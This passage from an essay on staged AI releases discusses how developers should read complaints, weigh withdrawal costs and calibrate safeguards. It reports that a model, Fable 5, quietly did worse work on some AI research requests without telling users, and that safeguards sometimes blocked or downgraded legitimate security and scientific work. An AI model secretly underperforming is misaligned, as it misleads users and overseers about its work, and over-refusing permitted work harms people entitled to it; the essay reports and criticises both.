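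Before widening access, a developer should check whether its evidence covers the people who will get the model next. Two weeks with few complaints from cybersecurity professionals provide almost no evidence about how a lonely teenager will use it. The developer should wait if testers can still defeat the safeguards, if the model has harmed an outsider and nobody knows why, or if nobody has tested it on the next group's likely uses.

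Developers can also restrict what early users do. Anthropic urged its partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do hard-to-reverse damage.

#### General release

After a general release, complaints are more likely to reveal rare faults because many more people are using the model. If 1 in 50,000 of 500 million users comes to harm, and only one victim in a hundred reports it, the developer will still receive about 100 reports, but it will have to find them among all the others. Google (2026) says it asks users for feedback, examines usage records and watches social media after a launch. A developer that ranks reports by how many people agree with them will probably put a disliked colour scheme above a rare injury.

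The complaints about Fable 5 in June 2026 show the value of reading complaints in detail. At launch, the model did worse work on some AI research requests without telling the user. Dean Ball, an AI researcher and policy analyst, called this "shockingly hostile", according to *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article. Anthropic kept a restriction on such work but stopped hiding it. The model would now refuse the request or pass it to a less capable model, and tell the user either way. The concealment had been a fault whether or not the restriction was justified, and Anthropic could correct it separately.

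The developer needs other evidence for harms that users don't notice. It can keep a randomly chosen group of users on the old model for several months and compare how they and the users of the new model are doing, though people in the old group may hear about the new model or get it elsewhere. Outsiders need a way to report what an agent has done to them, and the developer should promptly tell those affected when its own records show an intrusion.

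If testers can reproduce the mechanism behind a severe harm, the developer should reverse the release, even if only a few people have complained and use is rising. The developer should therefore keep the previous version ready, unless it has the same fault. If users already depend on the model and the danger isn't immediate, giving advance notice and keeping both versions available for a period will reduce the damage from withdrawal.

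### Opposition to AI in general

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures about data centres, the large computer facilities that AI runs on, by CNBC's count. Voters opposed data centres in nearly every measure (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026). Meanwhile, more than a billion people use AI, and use keeps growing.

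Somebody can use a chatbot every day and still not want a data centre next door, and the people who live near one face problems that users elsewhere don't. Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Residents can check these claims against bills, permits and measurements, and growth in AI use doesn't show that any of them are wrong.

The votes are good evidence of opposition to data centres in the places that held them. They probably overstate opposition elsewhere, because campaigners are more likely to get a measure onto the ballot where many people already object, as with the suburban votes on Stockholm's congestion charge. The votes aren't evidence that AI models harm their users.

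National polls about AI can't help a developer make decisions about a particular new model, because people's answers will be about the same whether that model is safe or dangerous. People who tell a pollster that AI worries them may be thinking of jobs, schools, war or their electricity bill. Similarly, AAA's polls on self-driving cars couldn't distinguish Cruise from Waymo when both were on the road.

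If many people already distrust AI, even harmless releases will draw protest, so the size of a protest will be weaker evidence of harm. The content of a complaint loses much less of its value, because testers can reproduce a real fault whatever the person who reported it thinks of AI.

### The price of each mistake

Complaints are often wrong, so a developer that withdraws a model after every one will deprive people of something useful. Andrews similarly points out that waiting for evidence of harm makes society less likely to waste resources on insignificant concerns.

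Safeguards can also interfere with legitimate use. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it admitted that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests, though they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that some legitimate scientific and security work went to a weaker model instead. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks could slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity. If a false alarm keeps an engineer from repairing a security flaw, the people who rely on that software may remain exposed to it.

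Ignoring a correct complaint does more harm at each later stage of a release. A harm that affects 1 in 50,000 users will probably affect nobody in a trial of 10,000, but it will affect about 10,000 people after a release to 500 million. By then many others will depend on the model, and withdrawing it will hurt some of them.

Developers rarely have to choose between ignoring a complaint and withdrawing the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that withdrawing a model in a limited release would cost its users 100 units of benefit, and that a two-week pause before the next expansion would cost 5. The harm described in a complaint would cost 400 if the developer expanded the release and the complaint turned out to be true, and there is a 4% chance that it is:

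| Response | Average cost |
|---|---|
| **Ignore the complaint and expand** | 4% of 400 = 16 |
| **Withdraw at once** | 100 |
| **Pause, investigate, and withdraw only if it is true** | 5 + 4% of 100 = 9 |

The pause is the best choice even though the complaint is probably wrong. This assumes that two weeks is long enough to check the complaint and that existing users are safe in the meantime. Two weeks is usually too short to detect a delayed harm, so the developer may have to expand more slowly or keep the model from the people most likely to suffer. If current users are already suffering serious harm, pausing expansion won't protect them, and the developer should restrict or withdraw the model while it investigates.

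Many complaints are about safeguards. Users may be angry when a model refuses a harmless request, but people who avoid a cyberattack because the model refused to help with it have nothing to report. A developer that adjusts its safeguards by counting complaints will therefore tend to make them too weak. It would do better to have reviewers examine a random sample of blocked requests and a sample of allowed ones, and estimate how often each kind of decision was wrong.
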